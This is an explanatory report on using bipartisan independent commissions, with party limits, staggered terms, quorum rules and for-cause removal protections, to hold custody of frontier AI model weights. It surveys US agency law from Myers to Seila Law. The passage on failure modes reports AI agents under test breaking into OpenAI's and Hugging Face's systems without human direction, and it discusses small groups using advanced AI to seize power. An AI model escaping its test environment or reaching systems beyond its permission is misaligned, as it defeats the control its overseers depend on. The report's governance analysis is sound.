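# Bipartisan commissions and removal protections as safeguards for custody of frontier AI

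## What an independent commission is and what custody of frontier AI would involve

An independent commission is a U.S. government agency that several members run together and that Congress meant to shield from direct presidential control. The members vote on decisions and serve fixed terms. In many commissions, a party limit stops one political party from filling every seat, and a for-cause removal rule lets the president dismiss a member only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Most other federal agencies have a single head, whom the president may dismiss for any reason or none (at-will removal). Congress has set up independent commissions to police business competition, license nuclear reactors, settle labor disputes and manage the currency.

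A few companies now hold the most capable AI systems. One alternative is for an independent commission to hold them. Its members would come from both parties, and neither a president nor a company's executives could easily remove them, so in principle no one faction could use the systems alone. Whether that would work depends on how strong the safeguards are, and on whether rules that Congress wrote mostly for regulators suit a body that has to hold something dangerous itself.

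### The Federal Trade Commission and two relatives

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, is the standard example. Its founding statute of 1914 provides for five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. Each serves a seven-year term. Congress staggered the terms by giving the first five commissioners three, four, five, six and seven years, so that seats would open one at a time. Someone who fills a seat mid-term serves only the remainder, which keeps the schedule intact. The president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (malfeasance is wrongdoing in an official role), a list that does not include disagreement over policy.

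The president has chosen the FTC's chair since President Truman's reorganization plan of 1950, which took that power from the commissioners and put the chair in charge of staff and day-to-day spending. A commissioner whose term has expired stays until a successor takes over, and the remaining commissioners can use all of the agency's powers when seats are vacant. Congress evidently wanted the agency to keep working while the president and Senate argued over appointments, but the vacancy rule also gives an FTC with most of its seats empty the same legal powers as a full one.

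The FTC is one of 33 executive-branch boards and commissions with at least one full-time member whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026). The founding laws of 16 of them contain for-cause removal rules. The Service, which does policy research for Congress, gives two reasons why legislators wanted these rules. Many commissions issue binding regulations and judge individual cases, work that resembles a legislature's or a court's, and Congress wanted to keep it at some distance from the president. Legislators also assumed that experts would make better decisions on technical questions if political considerations weighed on them less.

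The details vary a good deal between agencies. The table compares the FTC with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, which heads the American central bank. The NRC's terms come from the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*, and the Federal Reserve's come from the U.S. Code's *Creation; membership; compensation and expenses* and the section after it.

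| Agency | Members | Term | Party limit | Removal rule in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years, staggered | At most 3 from one party | "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years, staggered | At most 3 from one party | The same three grounds |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years, staggered | None | "For cause", with no list of causes |

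Unlike the statutes for the other commissions, the Federal Reserve's allows a president to fill all seven seats with members of one party as they fall vacant. It does require that no two governors come from the same Federal Reserve district and that the president give "due regard" to financial, agricultural, industrial and commercial interests. The main obstacle to a quick takeover is the governors' long, staggered terms, of which no more than one ends in any two-year period. The Federal Reserve tells the public that governors cannot be removed over their policy views, although the statute's only standard for removal is "for cause".

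The last column gives the statutes as Congress wrote them, but some of those provisions are no longer valid. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's for-cause removal rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision leaves similar rules at dozens of other agencies legally vulnerable. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's rule the same day, the only exception so far according to the Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

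### Frontier AI, model weights and custody

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California wrote a more exact definition into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. As the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model).

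A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations is easy to apply, but as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models well behind the best. It is also an imperfect measure of danger. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may come to pose catastrophic risks too. This hardly matters for a law that requires developers to publish information, but it matters for custody, because a body that took in every model above the threshold would soon be guarding many that give their holder no special power. The case for custody is strongest for the few models that can do things no freely available model can.

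Such a commission would hold files containing a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines them as "the statistical parameters that drive a model's core behavior". Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

The location of a model's weights matters because it affects how much control the developer has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model on its own machines: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result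 on without the developer's knowledge. The paper argues against deliberately releasing the most capable models, but its reasoning applies equally to a copy that a foreign intelligence service or an employee steals.

Custody is control over where model weights are stored and who may copy, run, change or release them. A custody body is an institution that exercises this control on behalf of several parties, none of which can use the model alone. Copying and release deserve the strictest rules because nobody can reliably recall a copy, whereas a custodian can later withdraw permission to run a model.

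The term "custody" has a history in nuclear policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a frontier model that allied countries would train together to President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank with "control and custody of fissile material". The comparison is useful but limited, because an inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, while a thief can copy model weights without changing the original. The paper offers two ways of sharing the joint model. A central host could keep custody and answer users' requests, or the project could transfer the model to licensed organizations in each country, which would make every licensee a custodian.

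Engineers may be able to divide custody between one group that holds the machines and another that holds the decryption key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training so that the model will not run outside approved facilities until an oversight body grants the key. According to the paper, locking does not prevent misuse inside the approved facility, where researchers can already work with the model.

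*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Without technical control, a commission's votes would have no effect on the system. Fixed terms, party limits and removal rules are institutional measures that mainly affect independence and do little to supply information or time.

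### Holding a thing and regulating those who hold it

Nearly all US experience with independent commissions is in regulation, where an agency sets and enforces rules for others who hold what is being regulated. The FTC issues regulations, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, but it does not run the companies. The NRC, which took over the "licensing and related regulatory functions" of the Atomic Energy Commission, licenses reactors that power companies operate. The Federal Reserve is a partial exception because, besides supervising banks, it buys and sells securities itself through its open-market operations.

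A regulator depends on others to obey it. It can threaten a penalty or withdraw a license, and if the license holder defies it, it must go to court. That works tolerably well when violations are slow and the damage can be repaired, but poorly for a model that could do serious harm, or whose weights could be moved abroad, within hours. A custodian controls the model directly, so if it refuses, the model does not run. That control also makes a corrupt custodian far more dangerous than a corrupt regulator, because it can hand over the model itself instead of only letting others break the rules.

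*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares oversight bodies with different degrees of power while designing a board for a hypothetical government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's weapons plants, can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policies are binding, though the commissioners delegate much of the work to a staff of nearly 3,000. The paper proposes that the project's board decide directly whether the project may train a larger model or use a finished one for internal research. The board would stay out of strategic decisions about what the model is for, as far as possible, partly so that it does not accumulate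 too much power itself. This division is sensible for safety, but it leaves open the main gap in protection against one-person control, since a president could do as he liked with a model that the board had certified as safe. A full custody body would also need a say over how the model is used.

### How a custody body could fail

If the law allows at-will removal, a president could take over the commission by dismissing the members who resist, appointing a cooperative chair to direct the staff, and leaving the other seats empty. Under a vacancy clause like the FTC's, the remaining members would still have every power of the full body, including the power to release the weights. The president may not need to dismiss anyone. The Congressional Research Service observes that, whatever the removal rule, an appointee may choose to follow the president's preferences closely for political or policy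 reasons. A member who knows that dismissal is possible has one more reason to do so.

Insiders might take control of a frontier AI system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that AI companies may, through systems they use only internally, acquire abilities that once belonged to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that apply to states. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. The paper warns that with sufficiently advanced AI, a small group could seize power alone. The argument is about future systems, and no such seizure has happened. If the argument is right, moving the weights from a company to a commission does not remove the danger, because a small group at the commission will also have access.

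Existing statutes offer only partial protection. FTC and NRC members may hold no other job. Governors of the Federal Reserve may not own bank stock, and those who leave before completing a full term may not work for a member bank for two years. These rules are aimed at commissioners with outside interests, but the likelier culprits at a custody body would be the engineers who maintain the servers, or a chair who controls what colleagues see. The NRC's statute helps against a secretive chair by entitling every member to full access to information relating to the job. Access helps less when nobody understands what the information means. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time AI agents under test had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and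 those of another company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. No appointment rule would prevent a model from escaping, which is a failure of technical control, but the delay shows the risk for any board that relies on its staff to tell it when something is wrong.

Finally, the body might be unable to decide. The NRC can act only if at least three of its five members take part (a quorum), so three vacancies would stop it from acting. A supermajority rule, which requires more votes than a bare majority, lets a minority block action even when every seat is full. If a decision takes four votes of five, for example, two members can stop it. Both kinds of rule make capture harder, but the Congressional Research Service points out that both may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

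The harm a deadlock would do depends on what happens while the board is divided. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that development stop at each checkpoint unless a supermajority votes to continue, so a deadlock would halt it. Halting is the safer default for a new and untested model, but it would be much less safe if the country urgently needed the model to defend its computer networks against an attack. If a rule required four votes to shut down a model already in use, a deadlock would instead leave the model running.

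Protecting against one of these failures can make another more likely. A for-cause removal rule that stops a president from purging honest commissioners also protects a commissioner who is secretly working for the developer, at least until someone can establish grounds for dismissal. A high voting threshold makes it harder for a president or a clique to get the votes to release a model, but it also makes it easier for either to stop the commission from recalling one.

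## Fixed terms, party limits and voting rules

A president who cannot legally dismiss commissioners can still fill seats as members' terms expire. How soon this gives the president control depends on when the terms expire, whom the president may appoint, and how many votes the commission needs to act.

### Staggered terms and the wait for a majority

The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, one of which ends every 30 June. A president who takes office on 20 January can fill the first seat after five months and the third, which makes a majority, after two years and five months. The Federal Reserve Board's seven members serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. Presidents take office in odd-numbered years, so the first seat opens after one year. A president can fill two seats in one term, but filling four, a majority, takes seven years.

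FTC terms end less regularly. The first five ended in September of each year from 1917 to 1921, and each seat has come up every seven years since, so one term ends each year for five years, then none for two. A president who takes office in January 2029 would fill a third seat in September 2031. On the same schedule, the president who took office in January 2025 would not have filled a third seat until September 2029, eight months after the end of his term.

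| Agency | Majority | When terms end | Wait after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 3 of 5 | 30 June, every year | 2 years 5 months |
| Federal Trade Commission | 3 of 5 | September, in five years out of seven | 2 years 8 months to 4 years 8 months |
| Federal Reserve Board | 4 of 7 | 31 January, even-numbered years | 7 years |

The calculation assumes that every member serves a full term, that the Senate confirms each successor at once, and that no inherited member sides with the new president. In practice, a president can appoint a majority sooner if members resign early, but has to wait longer if the Senate is slow to confirm successors. *Not-So Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) measured how long this took at twelve regulatory commissions, including the FTC and the NRC but not the Federal Reserve, under presidents from Warren Harding to George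 W. Bush. The average was 26 months, three months less than the NRC's schedule of terms alone would require.

A president gets a majority much sooner if he can rely on members of his own party whom someone else appointed. Presidents who succeeded a member of their own party had a party majority within one or two months on average, while those who succeeded a member of the other party took 13 or 14. Jimmy Carter, at the NRC, was the only president in the data who never got a party majority at a commission. Devins and Lewis left out the Federal Reserve, where Kennedy and Nixon never got one either. By the end of the period the wait had grown to about 20 months for Clinton and George W. Bush, partly because the Senate was taking longer to confirm nominees.

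Commissioners and outgoing presidents both time their decisions strategically. On average, members from the president's party left eleven months before their terms ended, while members from the party out of power left about four and a half months early. Outgoing presidents tend to give their own partisans the seats with the longest time left to run. When a president from the other party takes office, the first seats to open are therefore often ones the new president's party already held, and filling them doesn't increase its share.

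The statutes also differ on what happens when a term ends before the Senate has confirmed a successor. An FTC commissioner stays until the successor takes office. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, may stay only until the end of the next session of Congress. Members of the NRC and of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between employers and unions, leave the day their terms end.

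A clause that lets members stay on after their terms end favors whoever likes the incumbent. The Senate can keep a commissioner whom the president dislikes by refusing to confirm a replacement, and the president can keep an ally without a confirmation vote by nominating nobody. Neither has to act quickly, and Ellen Weintraub was still serving on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, at the start of 2025, though her term had ended in 2007. Devins and Lewis found that a quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had stayed past the end of their terms, up from about 15 percent in Eisenhower's.

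Without such a clause, the seat stays empty, and the president cannot fill it with a temporary appointee. *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Nicholas R. Bednar and Todd Phillips*, which the two law professors filed in the Slaughter case, points out that Congress lets acting officials run executive departments but not independent commissions. A president therefore needs Senate confirmation to put his own people on a commission, but he can reduce the number of opponents there by waiting for their terms to end.

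Staggered terms do not protect against the first president to make appointments. When Congress creates a commission, the sitting president fills every seat, and the appointees' terms extend into later presidencies. Devins and Lewis think this is one reason presidents, who usually resist independent agencies, sometimes agree to them. One president would also choose all the first members of a new custody body for AI models, constrained only by the party limit and Senate confirmation.

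If the president can remove members at will, he no longer has to wait for terms to end before seats open at the NRC or the Federal Reserve. The quorum rule then determines what he can do. Suppose he inherits an NRC with three opponents and two allies. If he dismisses all three opponents, the two allies are one short of a quorum, and the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms another member. The firings of 2025 left several boards in this position. If he dismisses only two, his allies outvote the remaining opponent two to one, although that opponent could still halt business by refusing to take part. At an FTC with the same split, he could dismiss all three opponents, and his two allies could still exercise the commission's full powers.

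### What a party limit does and does not require

Party limits go back at least to 1882, when Congress set up a five-member commission to enforce a ban on voting by polygamists in Utah. Over the past century, Congress has put them in the statutes of at least forty bodies (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018, *Partisan Balance With Bite*). The usual wording, found in the statutes of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the FTC and the NRC, allows any one party at most three of the five seats.

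Such a rule caps each party at three seats but doesn't require the president to give the other two to the opposing party. A Republican president could comply by appointing three Republicans and then filling the other seats with two independents or two libertarians, or leaving them empty.

Presidents have seldom used independents in this way. Feinstein and Hemel examined 216 appointments to seats that the president's own party could not fill, at 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, and found seven independents. Three of the seven had worked for Republican senators and were appointed by Democratic presidents. Only one appointment drew a recorded complaint. In 1984 President Reagan put an independent, Mary Azcuenaga, in a Democrat's seat on the FTC, and a Democratic senator asked why Reagan could not find independents for Republican seats.

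A party can get around a limit on its seats, as happened at the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. At most four of the commission's eight members may belong to one party. In 2003 and 2004, two Republican members changed their registration to independent, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had been until recently. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, approved, concluding that only the other members' registration at the time of the new appointment mattered. Little was at stake because the commission has no power to regulate anyone. But the same reading would apply to a commission with custody of frontier AI, unless Congress wrote a stricter rule, such as one based on a nominee's registration over the previous five or ten years.

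A president can also get around the limit by choosing a member of the other party who agrees with him. Richard Nixon appointed James Quello to a Democratic seat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones. Quello had given $1,100 to Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that such appointees typically supported the president who had picked them. In the 1990s Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained of "Clinton Republicans".

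Enforcement of party limits is weak because hardly anyone has attempted it. As of 2018, Feinstein and Hemel knew of no case in which a litigant had asked a court to void an agency's decision because too many of its members came from one party. They also found no president who had openly exceeded a limit. Disputes were about whether presidents who followed the wording of the statute had also followed its purpose.

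If a president fills the five seats with three members of his own party and two real opponents, the three can win every vote by staying together. The two can read the papers, argue, publish a dissent and tell Congress what is going on, but they cannot stop anything. The FTC's minority can also force a full vote on delegated decisions, though the majority can still win it. Under a 1961 reorganization plan, the commission may delegate decisions to an individual commissioner or employee, but a majority less one, which is two votes at a full commission, can bring a delegated decision before the whole commission. Bednar and Phillips cite the plan as a sign that Congress and President Kennedy expected both parties to be present.

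Feinstein and Hemel describe a theory in which minority commissioners act as fire alarms because Congress can rely on them to object instead of watching every decision itself. They note that this may fail if the majority keeps information from the minority, dissenters are reluctant to speak against colleagues, or lawmakers ignore them. A custody body would probably work with classified information, and a dissenter who could not publish her reasons would have a much smaller audience than one at the FCC.

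A president could also leave the minority party's seats empty. Once he has three allies at the NRC, they can form a quorum by themselves. If he nominates nobody to replace the two opponents, their terms will expire one after the other, the second no later than four years and five months after his inauguration. The commission would then have three members, all from one party, and still comply with the statute.

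Party limits keep a president from filling a commission with members of his own party, but they also shorten his successor's wait for a majority. Feinstein and Hemel ask what would have happened without a limit at the SEC, where one of five terms ends each June. President Obama could have left behind five Democrats, and President Trump, who took office in January 2017, could not have built a Republican majority before June 2019. With the limit, Obama could leave at most three Democrats, and Trump could gain a majority when the first of their terms ended.

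### Whether party limits bring in real opponents

For a long time, the evidence on whether appointees like Quello were typical was mostly anecdotal. Feinstein and Hemel tested the question with a database by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which scores political donors by whom they give money to. The scores run from −2 for the most liberal to 2 for the most conservative, with a standard deviation of 1. Feinstein and Hemel found scores for 578 of the 722 people presidents appointed to the 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014, then compared the appointees from each president's own party with those from outside it.

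| President | Average score, own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| G. H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| G. W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were, on average, centrists. The gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was nearly two and a half times as wide under Obama as under Carter. From 2000 onward, Democrats had almost the same range of ideological scores whether a Republican or a Democratic president appointed them, and the same was true of Republicans.

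A comparison with the rest of the executive branch suggests that the party limits were responsible, and that their effect grew from small in the 1980s to large by the 2000s. Reagan's appointees to agencies with party limits were ideologically similar to his other senior appointees. Obama's appointees to such agencies formed a liberal cluster and a conservative cluster almost as large, while his other appointees formed a single liberal cluster.

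Why party limits began to work matters to anyone who wants to rely on them. One explanation is that opposition senators can block nominees who belong to their party in name only. Devins and Lewis favor this explanation, and describe senators holding up nominations, often those of the president's own choices, until he accepts a loyal member of their party. The other explanation is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became scarce, so a president who wants a competent member of the other party must now choose mostly among real opponents.

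Feinstein and Hemel's data fit the scarcity explanation better. If the Senate were the cause, presidents should choose stronger opponents when the other party holds more Senate seats, but the data show a slight relationship in the opposite direction. In November 2013, Senate Democrats changed the rules so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominees, and Republicans could no longer block them. Yet Obama's Republican appointees over the next year were a little more conservative than those of the year before. These comparisons involve few appointments and cannot show whom a president would have chosen without Senate confirmation. Still, the steady widening of the gap fits the slow sorting of the two parties much better than it fits the shifts in Senate control.

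If that is right, the protection depends on the parties staying distinct, which Congress does not control. The NLRB has no statutory party limit, only a custom dating from the Eisenhower years, yet its appointees from outside the president's party were about as distant from him as those at agencies with a statutory limit. Statutory limits had little effect when the parties overlapped, and they might have little effect again if the parties came to overlap or if a president built a personal following inside the other party.

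The study also relies on donations, which may not predict how a commissioner will vote on a reactor license. Feinstein and Hemel checked whether FCC commissioners changed their giving after appointment and found little movement, but a third of the FCC appointees had given to both parties. Daniel Ho studied the FCC's votes and found that most members from outside the president's party were genuine partisans. That method needs many split votes, and NRC commissioners had written an average of only three dissents and concurrences each, compared with 172 at the FCC. The best evidence about voting therefore comes from an unusually political agency, and there is almost none from the NRC, whose work is closer to holding dangerous technology. The study's data also stop in 2014 and include only people who took office, so they would not show whether a president had left the other party's seats empty.

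The sorting of the parties also has a drawback. Devins and Lewis found that presidents did not take over commissions quickly, contrary to their initial suspicion. But they concluded that a president who does get a majority has more influence than his predecessors had, because members of his party are now less likely to disagree with him. A commissioner in 1965 might have crossed party lines over a particular case. Today a president with three allies on a five-member commission can count on their support more than he could have then, though the two opponents are also more likely to oppose him consistently.

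In a later survey (discussed in a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site), the same two scholars examined whether commissioners reach across party lines and keep policy stable between administrations. They found no advantage for the major independent agencies. Devins, one of the two, had grown more pessimistic by 2026, arguing in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political give-and-take has mattered more than the statutes or the Supreme Court's removal cases, and that congressional leaders who benefit from partisan division have let presidents take control.

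### Quorums and supermajorities

On a commission split 3–2, the minority can outvote the majority only if a majority member defects, so a minority veto has to come from the voting rules. Bednar and Phillips explain that under the default common-law rules, a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Two members of a five-member commission can therefore bind all five when only three attend.

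The effect of vacancies depends on how a commission defines its quorum. The NRC always requires three commissioners, however many seats are vacant. The FTC requires a majority of the commissioners in office, so its quorum shrinks as members leave, and a single remaining commissioner could act alone. A fixed quorum protects against a few remaining members acting for the whole commission, but vacancies can leave the commission unable to act. In 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, then a three-person board, lost the power to issue new rules after the nominee for its vacant chair withdrew.

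Commission members who expect vacancies to stop them from acting look for ways around the problem. In late 2007 the NLRB had four of its five members and was about to lose two more, so it delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three soon left, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases in the board's name over more than two years. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that they had lacked the authority to do so. The ruling came long after the decisions had taken effect, and a court could not have undone them if they had been decisions to copy or release a file.

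A higher quorum can ensure that someone from outside the majority party takes part, which a party limit alone cannot. If a five-member commission needs four members present and only three may come from one party, it cannot meet without at least one member from outside that party. The president would then have to fill at least one of the other two seats to have a working commission. The rule would also give the two minority members a veto, whether or not Congress intended it, because they could stop any meeting by staying away together.

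A supermajority rule explicitly gives a minority of commissioners a veto, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the main federal example. It has six members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. Its statute requires four votes to open an investigation, go to court, issue a regulation or give a formal advisory opinion. When all six seats are full and split three to three, neither party can do any of these things without at least one vote from the other.

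The same threshold gets harder to meet as members leave. With five in office, two can block an action, and with four, any one member can. With three, the commission cannot take such an action even if everyone agrees. As Devins and Lewis describe, at the end of 2007 the FEC had one empty seat, two members serving past the end of their terms, and three with temporary appointments that would lapse with the congressional session. Senate Democrats objected to one Republican nominee, Hans von Spakovsky, and Republicans would not allow the others to be confirmed without him. The temporary appointments lapsed, leaving two commissioners until the Senate confirmed new ones in mid-2008. The FEC lost its quorum twice more between September 2019 and December 2020.

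Deadlock has also become common when all the seats are filled. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who resigned in 2017, reported that the share of substantive enforcement votes that ended in a split rose from about 3 percent in 2006 to about 30 percent in 2016. Her count depends on which votes are considered substantive, and she was a party to the dispute. Republican commissioners did not deny that they often blocked cases, but replied that Congress had chosen an even number of seats and a threshold of four votes so that neither party could turn the agency against the other.

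The FEC's voting rule has kept either party from acting alone to use campaign-finance law against its rivals, a kind of protection that a 3–2 commission lacks. It has also meant that a candidate or donor whom three commissioners want to investigate can often escape, because a case does not go forward on a tied vote.

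## Removal protection from Humphrey's Executor to Seila Law

Party limits and supermajority rules do little good unless commissioners who vote against the president can keep their seats. From 1935 until the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in 2026, the for-cause removal rule was their main legal protection.

### What a removal clause does in practice

A removal clause gives a dismissed official grounds for a lawsuit that the president may lose, but it cannot stop the president from sending the dismissal letter. A court may have to decide whether the statute limits removal, whether the president had one of the permitted reasons, and whether the Constitution lets Congress impose the limit. Courts have decided the leading cases on the statute's meaning or on the Constitution, because the presidents involved did not try to prove neglect or wrongdoing.

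Courts start by presuming that the president can dismiss officials at will. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), traces this presumption to two early cases. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Court read a federal prosecutor's four-year term as a maximum, so President Cleveland could dismiss him sooner. The statute in *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903) listed grounds for removing customs appraisers, in the same words that Congress later used for the FTC, and limited how many appraisers could belong to one party. The Court nevertheless let President McKinley dismiss an appraiser for no stated reason. The justices held that only very clear language could take away the president's removal power, and that the list merely entitled an appraiser accused of misconduct to notice and a hearing.

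Even an official who wins a removal case may get only money. The plaintiffs in the three main cases between 1926 and 1958 all sought unpaid salary, and none of the dismissed officials went back to work. One died before the courts ruled, and another's commission had shut down years before he won. Judges can also order an agency to let an official keep working, as some did in 2025, but the official stays out of office until they do. A few weeks' absence seldom changes much at a regulator, but at a body with custody of a frontier model, the remaining members could vote in that time to release the weights.

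The clause therefore protects mainly by deterrence. A president who expects to lose in court has a reason not to try.

### From Myers to Free Enterprise Fund

The modern law of removal began with *Myers v. United States* (1926), which the Supreme Court recounts at length in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster, and Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, upheld the firing. He reasoned that a president must see that the laws are carried out, cannot do so alone, and so must be able to dismiss subordinates he can no longer answer for. Taft also relied on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 with wording that assumed the president could dismiss the officials who led them. *Myers* ended the Senate's veto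 over removals. The Congressional Research Service observes that the opinion's sweeping language also cast doubt on laws that merely limit the president's reasons for removal, although the case did not involve such a law.

Nine years later the Court made a large exception. William Humphrey, a Hoover appointee with five years left in his term on the FTC, refused to resign, and President Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that the FTC used no executive power. In their view, it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust suits, and otherwise acted in a "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial" way. They added that someone who serves at another's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that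 person's wishes. They distinguished *Shurtleff* because the customs appraisers had no fixed terms, so a limit on removal would have given them jobs for life. After this ruling, Congress could protect commissioners by setting a term and listing the grounds for removal, and it did so at many agencies.

*Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended the protection to officials whose statute did not mention removal. The War Claims Commission decided compensation claims from Americans imprisoned or interned by the enemy during the Second World War. President Eisenhower dismissed one of its members so he could appoint his own choice. The Court inferred that Congress had meant to shield the commissioners, because their whole job was to judge individual claims. Few agencies can rely on that inference, since most commissions also write rules.

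*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) changed the test for removal limits. Congress had created independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior officials, and allowed the attorney general to remove them only for good cause. Prosecution is plainly executive work, so the Court could not uphold the law on the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for a 7–1 majority, asked instead whether the limit impeded the president's ability to perform his constitutional duty, and found that it did not. No other test the Court adopted gave Congress as much freedom to limit removal. But Rehnquist conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now be considered at least partly executive, and opponents of the commissions later relied on that concession.

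Vermeule reads the *Morrison* test as making removal protection suspect wherever the Constitution gives the president specific authority over the subject, as it does over the armed forces. He doubts that Congress could have protected a secretary of defense from removal. A commission holding AI models with military uses might have faced the same objection even in 1988, when *Morrison* was decided.

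In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court struck down a double layer of removal protection by five votes to four. The board oversees the auditors of public companies and sits within the SEC. The SEC could remove board members only for cause, and both sides in the case agreed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The government argued that the SEC already controlled the board's budget, rules and sanctions, but the majority answered that power over an agency's work is no substitute for power to dismiss the people who run it. The ruling left a single layer of protection lawful. A custody body whose statute shielded the commissioners from the president, and a chief security officer from the commissioners, would have been vulnerable to challenge under this rule.

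### Seila Law and the single director

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Bureau enforces 19 federal consumer-protection statutes, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020). A single director ran it for a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

The Supreme Court case *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) arose from an investigation, not a firing. The Bureau demanded information from a law firm to find out whether it had broken telemarketing rules while providing debt relief. The firm refused, arguing that the Bureau's structure was unconstitutional. An accounting firm under investigation had also helped bring *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). A court can therefore strike down a removal clause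 even when the president does not want to dismiss anyone, because any company that an agency investigates has a motive to challenge the clause.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, started from the rule in *Myers* that officials who use executive power serve at the president's pleasure, and he recognized two exceptions. *Humphrey's Executor* covered expert bodies of several members that do not wield substantial executive power. *Morrison* covered inferior officers (officials who work under a superior other than the president) with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. The Bureau's director fit neither exception, having run the agency alone, written binding rules, decided cases and sought penalties in court.

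Roberts then refused to add a third exception because, in his view, the Bureau concentrated too much power in one person. He argued that the Constitution divides power everywhere except in the presidency, and that the president has to win a national election. The director held great power alone but was neither elected nor answerable to anyone who was. Because the director's term lasted five years, a president might serve four without choosing one, whereas each president could expect to fill some seats on a commission with staggered terms. The Bureau also got its money through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, which deprived the president of influence over its budget.

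This reasoning would count heavily against giving one protected official custody of a frontier model. But the Court's remedy was to let the president dismiss the director, which does not involve a second person in any decision. It does not help those whose main fear is that a president will use the model alone.

Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, denied that the Constitution contained Roberts's general rule. She argued that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss even senior officers. She also pointed out that President Lincoln had signed a law restricting his own power to remove the Comptroller of the Currency, a single official who oversaw national banks. Roberts replied that Congress had passed that law without discussion during the Civil War and abandoned it a year later.

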